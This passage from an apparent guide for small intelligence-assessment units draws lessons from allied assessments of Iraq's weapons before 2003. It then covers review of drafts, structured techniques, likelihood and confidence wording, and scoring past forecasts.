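INR then went further than the Department of Energy, which still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Energy's reasons were that Iraq was also seeking magnets and balancing machines, had reassembled some of its nuclear scientists, had been active at suspect sites and had reportedly tried to buy uranium. INR asked whether those activities made a convincing case without the tubes, and in the October estimate it called the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment". The other purchases had possible uses outside a nuclear programme, and some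 appeared to be for missiles.

The experts disagreed about the tubes, so following them was not enough to reach the right answer. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident in its own view. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation. Iraqi engineers had demanded greater precision partly to make the rockets more accurate and partly to satisfy an intimidating boss. The CIA was right that this demand was odd, since Iraq also accepted lower-quality Iraqi-made tubes, but it misjudged the reason.

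The CIA also made its theory almost impossible to disprove. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the agency called that a likely cover story. An analyst can reasonably suspect a cover story, but should then decide what evidence would count against that suspicion.

A foreign intelligence service reported that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a processed form of uranium ore. INR called the claims about Iraq buying uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Most other agencies gave the story little weight, and the October estimate left it out of the key judgements. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the documents behind the story were not authentic. INR deserves credit for saying in the estimate that the claim was weak, but its published objection is too brief to show whether it had already spotted the forgery.

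Allies found the story harder to judge. Within a couple of months of the CIA's first report, other American agencies had indicated that it was not credible, but a committee of the Australian Parliament noted that nobody told Australia or Britain. The British American Security Information Council (2018) argues that American and British agencies hid information from each other, and that the CIA's silence helped the story last almost until the war. Britain stood by its claim, saying it had a second, independent source.

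ONA said it first learned of the American dispute over the uranium when it received the full classified estimate on 22 January 2003. A former INR analyst, Greg Thielmann, said that INR had told ONA of its doubts in early 2002, but ONA's director later told a Senate committee that Thielmann had no personal knowledge of this. Whenever it learned of the dispute, ONA took the CIA's view because it was the mainstream one. It did not treat INR's dissent as a reason to check the claim, and it did not tell ministers that anyone disagreed.

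INR did much less well on chemical and biological weapons. The October estimate said that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to produce them, had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of them, and INR recorded no dissent. INR was also slightly wrong about Iraq's nuclear programme, as it allowed for "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort" when there was none.

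One possible reason for the difference is that the nuclear case rested on objects experts could measure and argue about. Virtually all the American information about mobile biological plants came from a source code-named Curveball, who had made it up. INR had no seized laboratory to examine and no equivalent of the Energy Department to point out a better explanation. When American forces found two suspicious trailers after the invasion, INR did object that it was premature to treat them as evidence of biological weapons.

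### Australia's reliance on its allies

In Australia, two units read the same allied reports. According to the Australian Parliament's *The Independence of the Assessments*, partners supplied about 97 percent of the country's intelligence on Iraq. The number of reports grew tenfold between the first eight months of 2002 and the seven and a half months before the invasion. The share from sources whose earlier reports had proved reliable rose from 11 to 22 percent.

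Analysts were left with far more doubtful material despite this apparent improvement. If the first period had brought 100 reports, 89 would have come from sources without a proven record. The second period would have brought 1,000 reports, with 780 from such sources. ONA had three or four analysts to deal with nearly nine times as many of these reports, alongside their other work.

Flood found that the source descriptions sent with foreign reports mostly came from a small set of standard phrases. Australian agencies generally accepted the reliability rating that a partner supplied, and an analyst with no other source on a subject had little basis for challenging it. Andrew Wilkie, an ONA analyst who left the agency shortly before the war, was far more critical of Australia's assessments than Flood was, but he made the same complaint about missing information on sources.

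Standard wording in intelligence reports can hide serious doubts about a source, as the case of Curveball shows. American intelligence leaders learned of such doubts about him before the invasion but failed to tell the secretary of state, Colin Powell, who was preparing a speech to the United Nations. A ministry in Canberra had little chance of hearing about them. The October estimate also included information from another source whom American officials already knew to be a fabricator, because there was no reliable system for recalling bad reports. A small unit should therefore ask its partners for corrections to old reports as well as for new reports.

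### ONA's change of tone

In July 2002 ONA and DIO wrote that Iraq likely had small stocks of chemical and biological agents, although they also thought it had most likely hidden a sizeable amount of anthrax. On 12 September ONA wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of new chemical or biological weapons production in Iraq. A day later, an unclassified document that ONA coordinated described Iraq as "highly likely" to have such weapons. Both statements could be true, since the first is about production and the second about possession. The Australian Parliament's committee found that ONA's language was generally more definitive from 13 September on.

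The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade had asked for the second document so that ministers could use it in speeches. DIO said that the contributing agencies had not formally cleared the final version. ONA told the parliamentary committee that the tone differed because the document was unclassified, but the committee was not convinced. It considered whether ONA had copied the British dossier, but ONA said it had not seen the dossier until almost a week later. The committee suspected that ONA had responded, at least unconsciously, to a policy already under way.

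A week later ONA was cautious again, saying that the British dossier contained no "killer fact" and warning against relying on the tubes or the uranium story. Its language hardened over the following months. On 31 January 2003 it concluded that Saddam "must have WMD", citing a report that Iraq had ordered an artillery unit to make sure inspectors found no chemical residue on its equipment. DIO had the same information but did not draw that conclusion.

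Flood dated the only significant split between the agencies to late January 2003, four months later than the committee did. He had seen substantial volumes of the intelligence and assessments, whereas the committee saw extracts from 26 ONA papers and from 14 of DIO's 189, so Flood is the better guide to what the agencies believed overall. The committee's comparison is still useful because it shows how much firmer the wording became when it was meant for the public rather than an official. Flood's review found that intelligence assessments made up only about a third of the September document.

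More broadly, Flood criticised both agencies for not properly challenging their starting assumptions about Iraq. Managers questioned particular judgements, but he found little evidence that anyone had systematically tested the belief that Saddam would want to keep his weapons. Specialists on Iraq's politics and specialists on weapons also did not combine their work well. ONA and DIO wrote two short joint papers, one of two pages and one of three and a half, but no full National Assessment. They seldom considered how useful a small stock of old weapons would be.

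Some of ONA's staff thought that extra people might have given them time to consider other explanations, and Flood agreed that more analysts would have led to more challenge within the agency. But he doubted that a better process would have changed the basic judgement that Iraq had such weapons. He thought it might, at best, have produced papers with more caveats and some alternative scenarios. He considered both agencies' conclusions reasonable and relatively cautious given the available information.

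The American commission criticised its own agencies more harshly. It accepted that Saddam's past behaviour made hidden weapons a sensible starting hypothesis, but argued that analysts could and should have come much closer to the truth. The inquiries disagreed partly because they were judging different assessments. DIO had said that stocks were probably limited and that it knew of no new production, whereas the American estimate said production had resumed.

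The Canadian assessment also weakens Flood's argument. He pointed out that the opposite conclusion, that Iraq had no weapons ambitions or capability, would have been much harder to justify. IAS made a more limited claim, that any leftovers were probably tiny and that it saw no convincing evidence of renewed nuclear or chemical programmes. Its analysts reached this view in August 2002 while depending heavily on the same allies, so a better process could plausibly have produced it in Canberra too.

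### How much to infer from finding nothing

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance (odds of 4 to 1) that Iraq has an active weapons programme, and then a search finds nothing. Leaving false alarms aside, the search was certain to find nothing if Iraq has no programme. If Iraq does have one, the chance of finding nothing depends on how well Iraq can hide it.

If an active programme would stay hidden 70 percent of the time, the analyst multiplies the odds by 0.7, which lowers them from 4:1 to 2.8:1, a probability of about 74 percent. If it would stay hidden only 20 percent of the time, the odds fall to 0.8:1, or about 44 percent. Two analysts who start with the same belief and read the same empty report can therefore end up on opposite sides of 50 percent.

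IAS's different levels of confidence fit this reasoning. A nuclear programme needs large facilities and many imports, so a lack of evidence was a strong reason to doubt that one existed. It was a weaker reason to doubt the existence of a biological laboratory, which can fit in an ordinary building.

According to the WMD Commission, some American analysts treated contrary information as a sign that Iraq was hiding its programmes successfully. In the arithmetic, this means assuming that searches would never find a programme even if it existed. The odds then stay at 4 to 1 however many searches find nothing, and the analyst cannot discover that the original belief was wrong.

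They had a reason for thinking this way. In November 1990, American agencies detected no coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme and judged a bomb unlikely before the late 1990s. Inspectors then discovered that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. An analyst who had reasoned in 1990 as IAS did in 2002 would probably have been wrong.

By 2002, though, a weapons programme would have been harder to hide. Inspectors had spent most of the 1990s in Iraq, and its imports were closely watched. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by 18 March 2003 the UN team for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. The nuclear inspectors carried out another 237 and found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

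Even if a programme has a 70 percent chance of escaping detection in any one search, it has only about a 17 percent chance of escaping five independent ones. An analyst who was 80 percent confident that the programme existed should therefore be about 40 percent confident after five such searches find nothing. But searches are often not independent. If Iraq had kept everything in a single underground site that no inspector knew about, more visits to factories would have added little. Analysts needed to ask whether inspectors were checking new places and following up the agencies' best leads. The inspectors did some of both, visiting 88 sites that were new to them and looking into Powell's claims about mobile laboratories.

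ONA's argument in early 2003 relied instead on evidence that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors. Such deception does make hidden weapons more likely, but the size of the increase depends on how often Iraq would obstruct inspectors even if it had no weapons. Suppose it would do so 90 percent of the time if it had weapons and 60 percent of the time if it did not, perhaps out of habit, pride or a wish to keep enemies guessing. Obstruction then raises the probability that it has weapons from 80 to about 86 percent.

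In February 2003 ONA called Iraq's deception "otherwise inexplicable". If an unarmed Iraq would obstruct inspectors only 5 percent of the time, obstruction raises the probability that Iraq had weapons to almost 99 percent. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the analyst can think of another motive for obstruction. Flood thought it reasonable to assume that Saddam would cooperate to save his government if he had nothing to hide, but also noted that the regime seemed to value uncertainty about its weapons. ONA could have considered that motive at the time.

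### Why the units disagreed

Luck could explain part of Canada's success. If each of the five units had a one-in-five chance of being sceptical regardless of the evidence, the chance that at least one would be sceptical was about 67 percent, and that unit would have looked wise afterwards. Barnes says that IAS was also generally right about American policy, the regional effects of the war and Iraq's later instability. That makes pure luck less likely, but he is judging work that he wrote or supervised.

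Size is a poor explanation for these differences. IAS did well despite being tiny, while ONA, also small, became too certain. DIO was much larger than ONA and stayed more cautious. INR did well on one type of weapon and badly on two others at the same size. Having few analysts may have made it harder for ONA to check the many new reports, but it did not stop IAS from noticing what was missing.

Political pressure is harder to assess. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it had changed American judgements, and Flood found none in Australia. Both inquiries relied partly on asking analysts whether they had given in to pressure, which few would readily admit and some might not have noticed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the sudden hardening of American assessments in 2002 suggested undue influence but did not prove it. Barnes considers the absence of political pressure in Canada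 the most important difference from the United States. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave examples of pressure on American analysts but doubted that their conclusions would have been very different without it.

The effect of politics on published documents is much clearer. Blair's press secretary, Alastair Campbell, sent the head of the Joint Intelligence Committee 16 suggestions for the British dossier, most of which made it firmer. He complained that the word "may" was weak in a passage claiming that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes, and the committee's head replied that he had tightened the language. Two days later, defence intelligence officers objected in writing to parts of the draft. They were told that new intelligence supported those parts but was too sensitive for them to see.

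Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (2003) called the dossier's publication unprecedented. It cleared Campbell of exaggerating the contents but said the dossier should have acknowledged the officers' dissent. In the United States, the public version of the October estimate left out INR's dissent, many phrases such as "we judge" and a table showing where confidence was low. These omissions help explain why the public heard so little doubt, but not why the classified estimate was also wrong.

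Political pressure looks less decisive when units under the same government are compared. IAS and CSIS disagreed in Ottawa, as did ONA and DIO in Canberra, and INR and the CIA in Washington. Even without interference from its own ministers, a unit can be reluctant to contradict a partner that supplies its information. CSIS may have felt this pressure because it needed American cooperation in its daily operations.

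Differences in starting assumptions fit the pattern better. American analysts tended to assume that Saddam would rebuild his weapons as soon as he could, so they explained missing evidence as concealment. IAS assumed that he still wanted such weapons but might have suspended the work, so missing evidence could indicate inactivity. INR was sceptical about the tubes but less so about chemical and biological weapons. However, most of what we know about IAS's assumptions comes from people recalling them after they had turned out to be right.

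Technical knowledge probably mattered too. All of DIO's weapons analysts on Iraq had relevant qualifications or experience, and several had worked with the UN inspectors, as had some of the Canadian defence scientists whose work IAS used. One British objection to the dossier came from a former inspector who had visited the chemical plant in question and considered its purpose legitimate. None of ONA's analysts on Iraq's weapons had a technical background in them. Specialists can be wrong, as the US Army was about the rockets, but people who had seen Iraq's factories were better placed to say what a working programme would look like. ONA could have used that knowledge by asking DIO, in the same city, to clear the September document before ministers used it.

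## Reviewing a draft and stating how sure the unit is

Asking DIO to clear the document would have been a kind of review, in which someone other than the author checks a paper for mistakes before readers rely on it. Review is hardest to arrange in a small unit, where the author may be the only person there who knows the subject.

### Challenging a lone expert

Suppose the analyst on the border crisis writes that war within 30 days is likely, mainly because the northern army has moved its field hospitals. The unit's Africa analyst, reviewing the draft, can ask what an ordinary exercise would look like or notice that the summary is worded more confidently than the text, but probably won't know that the northern army takes its hospitals on exercise every spring.

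A manager who doesn't know the country can still question the author's reasoning, for example by asking what the author expected six months ago, what has been a surprise since, and which report would change the paper if it proved false. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2006), in *A Holistic Vision for the Analytic Unit*, wanted American supervisors to spend more time on such questions and less on fitting papers into set formats. They thought analysts needed continuous mentoring to have the confidence to rethink comfortable assumptions. Flood had found that this kind of challenge was weak in Australia before the Iraq war.

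The times in this table are rough guesses for a six-page paper, not measurements.

| Check | Time per paper | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague from another subject | 2 hours | Gaps in the argument; vague wording | Wrong facts about the country |
| Manager's questions | 1 hour | Untested assumptions; unexplained changes since the last paper | Anything the manager also assumes |
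| Interdepartmental expert group | 8 working days across government, plus a wait of a week or more | Missing evidence; technical mistakes | Errors that every department shares |
| Outside reader | 1 day, plus half a day to remove secrets | Outdated views; forgotten history | Mistakes in the secret reports |
| Recorded dissent | 2 hours | Disagreement hidden by compromise wording | Anything nobody disputes |

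If the hypothetical unit of 20 analysts writes one full assessment a year on each of its 70 portfolios, having a colleague read every draft takes 140 hours. That is about 19 working days, or less than 1 percent of the unit's writing time. Review by expert groups takes far longer. If six people from other departments each give a day to each paper and the author gives two, reviewing all 70 papers would take 140 days of the unit's time and 420 days of the other departments' time. Limiting the groups to the 15 most important papers would cut this to 30 and 90 days.

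### Expert groups in Britain and Canada

In Britain, a member of the Assessments Staff has traditionally taken a draft to a Current Intelligence Group of specialists from across government before it goes to the Joint Intelligence Committee. Canada has used similar interdepartmental groups, one of which completed the August 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons. A flow chart in the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat's *IAS Dissemination* shows the other steps in Canada's review. IAS directors review each full paper, staff consult other departments and foreign partners, and the most formal papers then go to two levels of senior officials.

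These groups are especially useful to a lone expert, who can meet a diplomat and a defence scientist who know the same country. But the paper has to wait for all of them, and often for their superiors too.

The Foreign Interference Commission's *In Camera Examination Summary* describes how one Canadian draft stalled. In autumn 2021 Martin Green, who then ran IAS, proposed a joint paper with CSIS on foreign interference in Canada and abroad. In early December his analysts wanted him to sign and distribute it. Green refused because long papers normally went to a committee of senior officials first and he wanted comments from David Morrison, the acting national security adviser. On 16 December Morrison commented on the paper's tone and told Green that some of the activities it described were ordinary diplomacy.

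This challenge was useful. Green accepted that some of the activities might have been ordinary, but he thought that, together with others, they showed a growing trend. IAS made the changes, which he remembered as minor. Morrison then moved to the foreign ministry, and Green decided to wait for the new adviser, Jody Thomas. She arrived around the time of large protests in Canada and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Green kept raising the paper with her, but as far as he knew it never reached a meeting of deputy ministers, and IAS never finished it.

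Review caused only part of the delay, since a change of adviser and two crises would have held up many papers. Lisa Ducharme, IAS's director of operations, told the commission that drafts often stall for lack of resources or because events overtake them. She also said that reviewers routinely ask whether everyone agrees on the wording, because some analysts are more alarmist than others. Asking this can correct an alarmist draft, but if a paper needs everyone's agreement, one objection can delay it for months. Kerr and colleagues saw another risk in the United States, where papers were often watered down as more offices had to agree on them.

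### Dissent and outside readers

IAS could have printed the disagreement instead of trying to resolve it. A text box might have read: "Some officials regard several of these contacts as normal diplomacy. We agree that each could be, but judge that the overall pattern is not." This would have taken an hour or two to write and given deputy ministers the debate that Green hoped the paper would start.

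Official standards support this approach. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for analysts across the government, tells them to inform readers of significant differences that departments cannot resolve (PHIA, 2025). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, has a similar rule in its *Analytic Standards* (2015).

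Readers may not use a dissent even when it is printed, as ONA's response to INR's doubts about African uranium showed. They are less likely to overlook it if the unit places it beside the disputed judgement and specifies what evidence would settle the disagreement.

An analyst also needs someone to turn to if a manager refuses to print a dissent. Each American intelligence agency must name a person or office to hear such concerns. ODNI's ombuds is not allowed to hold any other post there, which helps keep the role neutral. A unit of 30 people cannot spare anyone to do only this job, and its deputy director has probably approved the disputed draft. The unit could ask another agency to lend someone for a few days a year.

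Outside experts can also review drafts. Kerr and colleagues wanted people outside the intelligence agencies to validate estimates, and *Prepared*, a set of proposals for Canadian intelligence, recommended security clearances for a limited number of outside experts. Until an expert is cleared, a small unit could send them the question without the secret evidence. The expert should answer it before seeing the draft, because people find it hard to ignore someone else's conclusion once they have read it.

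IAS has also brought in people from outside the intelligence agencies. By June 2024 it had run an exercise on AI and elections with staff from Elections Canada and the commission that organises leaders' debates, and sent the resulting report to its Five Eyes partners for comment. Each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. A draft of the 2021 paper on foreign interference eventually reached the media, and Green recalled feeling ill when he saw it on television.

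### What Britain changed after Iraq

In July 2004 Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, published an official review of the country's intelligence on Iraq's weapons. He recommended that the government consider whether the Assessments Staff had enough resources to question intelligence reports and think radically, and whether to give analysts their own career structure. The government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in 2005, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the Cabinet Office body that includes the post. PHIA now heads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts.

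PHIA's standards make it easier for a non-specialist to review a lone expert's work. Analysts have to keep a fully referenced copy of each paper, including evidence against its conclusions, and record how they tested rival explanations. Each judgement should have a probability and a timeframe, so that readers can later check it against what happened. A colleague who knows nothing about the country can check a paper for all of this in an afternoon.

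A central office like PHIA also saves small units from writing their own standards and training courses. In Canada, an academy attached to IAS trains analysts from across the government. These arrangements show what officials thought had gone wrong, but new posts and standards are not evidence that assessments became more accurate.

### Do structured techniques help?

Many agencies also teach structured techniques, step-by-step methods meant to reduce bias. An American law required their use from 2004. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), designed by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. An analyst using ACH lists the rival explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, taking the item's credibility into account. The analyst judges the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies to be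 the most likely.

Writing down the alternatives helps an analyst who has nobody to argue with. But Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, point out that Heuer left analysts to decide what "consistent" means. In the border example, one analyst might ask how likely reservists would be to board trains if an invasion were coming, and answer "almost certain". Another might ask how likely an invasion is, given the trains, and answer "not very". They would fill in the same square differently without knowing why.

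*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises the most relevant test, a randomised trial with 50 intelligence analysts. The researchers trained half of the analysts in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and told them to use it on a problem with four explanations and 12 pieces of evidence. The other half worked in their own way. The ACH group was no more accurate than the other group, reasoned less consistently, and by some measures made larger errors.

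The trial had only 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The two groups also worked more similarly than the researchers had intended, because four-fifths of the untrained analysts put the evidence into a grid like ACH's without being told to, and most of the trained ones ignored ACH's rule of counting only the inconsistencies. The trial is therefore better evidence about the value of ACH training than about the value of following ACH exactly.

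In a second trial, 191 law students received a scenario in which a suspect appeared guilty. Some learned ACH, and the others only received information about bias. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and they did not differ in how guilty they thought the suspect was. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the grid.

Dhami and colleagues tested the grid itself on 161 staff and students at a British university, most of them young women. They designed a problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one answer and people who also considered contrary evidence would choose another. The answer based only on supporting evidence was chosen by 62 percent of people who used Heuer's layout, 67 percent of those who read plain text, and 39 percent of those who saw the same grid turned on its side, with one explanation per row. A unit that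 uses ACH could try the turned grid with little effort, though one experiment with university staff and students is weak evidence.

The same researchers then gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and only 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone, so the problem that ACH is meant to solve may be less common among analysts than its supporters assume. Nine people used only contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Only three of them changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, while almost everyone who weighed both sides did.

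Heuer did not think that such experiments could settle the question. In 2010 he replied to calls for testing by arguing that looking for inconsistent evidence would improve analysis as a matter of common sense. He said he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not copy exactly how agencies used ACH. He had a point, since an exercise with 12 tidy pieces of evidence is very different from weeks of work on a real country. He also valued the grid for showing a group exactly where its members disagreed, which none of these experiments tested. Several researchers still recommend structured techniques. But if a fair test must match how agencies really use ACH, they should run one before requiring thousands of analysts to learn the method.

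Mandel and Tetlock prefer averaging several people's estimates. Suppose the author, a colleague and a manager separately put the chance of war at 80, 60 and 40 percent, which averages to 60 percent. If war breaks out, their squared errors are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, with a mean of about 0.19, while the squared error of the averaged estimate is 0.16. If there is no war, the mean is about 0.39 and the averaged estimate's squared error is 0.36. The averaged estimate's squared error is never larger than the mean of the individual squared errors, and it is smaller whenever the estimates differ.

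It may be reasonable to average an expert's estimate with those of two people who don't know the country. Mandel and Tetlock cite a forecasting tournament in which political experts did no better in their own field than experts from other fields did. A unit could record both the author's number and the average, and check over time which is more accurate. Collecting the numbers takes a few minutes if everyone writes theirs down before the discussion starts. If one person writes 40 percent and another writes 80, the group also knows what to discuss.

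A small unit with only half a day to check a draft should probably list the rival explanations, look for evidence against the preferred one and collect separate estimates. It should be wary of simply telling analysts to be less confident. Mandel and Tetlock worry that such warnings make analysts underconfident, and researchers have already found underconfidence in Canadian intelligence forecasts.

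### Putting likelihood into words

In 1951 an American estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the board responsible for such estimates how likely they had understood this to mean. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts how a misunderstanding of this kind helped to mislead President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The American military chiefs thought the plan to overthrow Fidel Castro with a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of success, but they told Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were good, although the report's author had meant "not too good".

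British and American agencies use fixed scales to state how sure they are. Britain's began in Defence Intelligence, part of the defence ministry, in the early 2000s, and analysts across the government now use an updated version.

| United States | Range | Britain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
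| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The American and British scales do not match. An American analyst would call an event with a 40 percent chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". If an analyst in a small New Zealand unit copied both phrases into one paper, the two countries would appear to disagree when they did not. Before quoting an ally's judgement, the analyst should look up the range of probabilities its wording covers and choose the unit's own word for that range.

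The British scale has gaps between its ranges, for example between 20 and 25 percent, so analysts don't have to argue about which side of a line a judgement falls on. A fixed scale also discourages sentences such as "if the talks fail, the army might attack", which sound like judgements but give no likelihood.

### How likely, and how well founded

These scales cover likelihood, but analytic confidence needs a separate statement. As Friedman and colleagues point out, most people would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads and have high confidence in that figure. In an assessment, the four combinations might look like this:

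- **Likely, high confidence.** "The president is likely to win next month's election. Our confidence is high because six separate polls agree and earlier ones proved accurate."
- **Likely, low confidence.** "The northern army is likely to cross the border this month. Our confidence is low because the judgement depends on one intercept."
- **Unlikely, high confidence.** "The central bank is unlikely to run out of foreign currency this year. Our confidence is high because it has large reserves and independent auditors have checked them."
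- **Unlikely, low confidence.** "The general is unlikely to join a coup. Our confidence is low because our last report on his views is eight months old."

The election and border forecasts might both mean a 70 percent chance. Another poll would probably move the election forecast by only a point or two, but one call to the collector could move the border forecast to 40 or 90 percent. A minister who can wait a day should therefore wait for that call before acting on the border paper.

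Each example uses one sentence for likelihood and another for confidence, as ODNI requires when a paper gives a confidence level. A reader told that a unit has "low confidence that an attack is likely" could easily think that an attack is unlikely. Even experienced agencies have blurred the two. A January 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election included an explanation of the likelihood scale, but according to Friedman and colleagues the key judgements used none of its terms. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence", but readers had to guess how probable each agency thought this was.

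A confidence rating of "low" can also cover very different problems, from an unreliable source to a fast-changing crisis. National Intelligence University (2024) argues that it is time to consider refining or replacing confidence levels. British analysts also rate confidence as high, moderate or low, but they add a statement of what is causing the uncertainty and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The statement is more useful than the rating because a minister can use it to decide whether to ask for another satellite image or wait a week.

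### Telling readers about thin coverage

A shortage of people can make a judgement less well founded. The analyst may read only some of the available reports and test one rival explanation instead of three, and fewer colleagues may review the draft. The unit may also go longer between updates, so the paper may depend on a year-old view of the country.

Official standards account for some of the effects of limited resources. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) bases the British confidence rating on the information used, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. ODNI's criteria include the quantity and quality of sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic, and they list old information as a cause of uncertainty. Under these standards, an analyst who tested few alternatives or used old reports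 should already have lower confidence. But neither standard mentions staffing, the number of reviewers or the share of available reports that the analyst read.

This omission can hide whether the evidence has never been collected or is waiting to be read. Collectors with no source in the northern army may need years to find one, whereas another person could get through 38 unread partner reports in the analyst's inbox within days. Both problems reduce confidence, but a minister can do far more about the unread reports.

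A small unit could attach a short coverage statement to its most important judgements:

> **Coverage.** One analyst follows this country and three others. She read all 14 embassy reports since 1 March and 22 of about 60 partner reports, which she chose by title. She tested two other explanations. Her manager and a colleague from another team reviewed the draft, but no other specialist did. We last examined the subject in full in November. Reading the remaining reports would take two days and could change our view of the timing.

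The analyst could write this statement in about ten minutes from notes that PHIA's standards already require. The last sentence is the most useful because it tells the reader what more time would add. The statement should affect the confidence rating, but it should not automatically push the likelihood towards 50 percent. An analyst who has read little about a country should keep the estimate closer to how often such events happen, which for coups and invasions is usually well below 50 percent.

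Managers might turn coverage statements into standard wording that readers skip, or use them to ask for more staff in every paper. A hostile government that obtained a statement would learn where the unit was weak, so the statement should have the same classification as the paper. There is no direct evidence that such statements lead to better decisions. A unit could test this by attaching them to half of its papers for six months and counting how often readers asked for more work or delayed a decision.

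### Numbers or words

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information forecasters lose when they use broad categories instead of numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions about world events between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each probability with the midpoint of the range that an analyst's phrase would cover, then rescored the forecasts by squared error. The table shows the average increase in error.

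| How the forecast was rounded | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven terms on the current US scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three ranges, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two ranges, like saying only "we judge" that something is so | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event a 97 percent chance and it happens, the squared error is 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 83.3 percent, the midpoint of the top third of the scale, raises the error to about 0.028, or 31 times as much, although both forecasts were good. A few cases like this can raise an average sharply. The median loss for superforecasters when forecasts were rounded to three ranges was much lower, at 55 percent.

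The study gives strong evidence against writing only "we judge" or using confidence levels to express likelihood. The evidence against the current American scale is much weaker, because most forecasters lost less than 1 percent of their accuracy by using it. The scale's narrow ranges at each end probably help, because they separate a 2 percent risk from a 14 percent one, while seven equal ranges would group them together.

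But the researchers assumed that readers would take each phrase to mean the middle of its range. Kent's colleagues didn't read "serious possibility" that way, so in practice words probably lose more information than the table suggests, especially if readers don't have the scale in front of them. The study is also a limited guide to intelligence work. The forecasters were volunteers who made their predictions 76 days in advance on average, and nobody asked them about hidden facts such as whether a country had a weapons programme.

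Many analysts object that numbers look more exact than the evidence allows. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal asked what the difference was between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. The study suggests that he was nearly right for most forecasters, since both figures count as "likely" and rounding them together loses little accuracy. PHIA similarly justifies using words on the grounds that most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data. But a unit can avoid false precision by writing "about 60 to 70 percent", and can use a confidence statement to explain how unreliable the figure is.

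A former American analyst thinks that even seven terms are too many and proposes four in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. The analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a tiny percentage used the official scale. The article overstates how finely the scale divides probability, since "likely" alone covers 25 percentage points. Four categories would probably lose more information than seven, but if analysts do ignore the current scale, a simpler one that they used would be an improvement. The claim that analysts rarely use the scale comes from one person's memory, and an agency could check it by searching last year's papers.

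The US Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. A small unit does not need to do the same. It can use the standard words in its papers, print the scale beside them and record an exact number in the referenced copy, which takes less than a minute per judgement. It should also print the number when a decision may depend on it. A minister might leave embassy families in place at a 56 percent chance of war and bring them home at 79 percent, but both are "likely" on the American scale.

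## Scoring past judgements

The exact number in a paper's referenced copy is useful when someone later checks what happened. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations never check, so they don't know how accurate they are or which way their analysts tend to err.

Memory is a poor guide to past judgements. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) describes research in which political experts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome than they were. If an analyst gave a border war a 60 percent chance and the war then broke out, they would probably remember having said at least 70 percent. Vague wording makes this error easier, because an analyst who wrote "might" can honestly remember meaning whatever fits the outcome.

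### Earlier attempts to keep score

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) reports that the committee judged 25 correct, three wrong and eight "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers admitted that they had sometimes hedged so much that they left themselves a wide margin of error.

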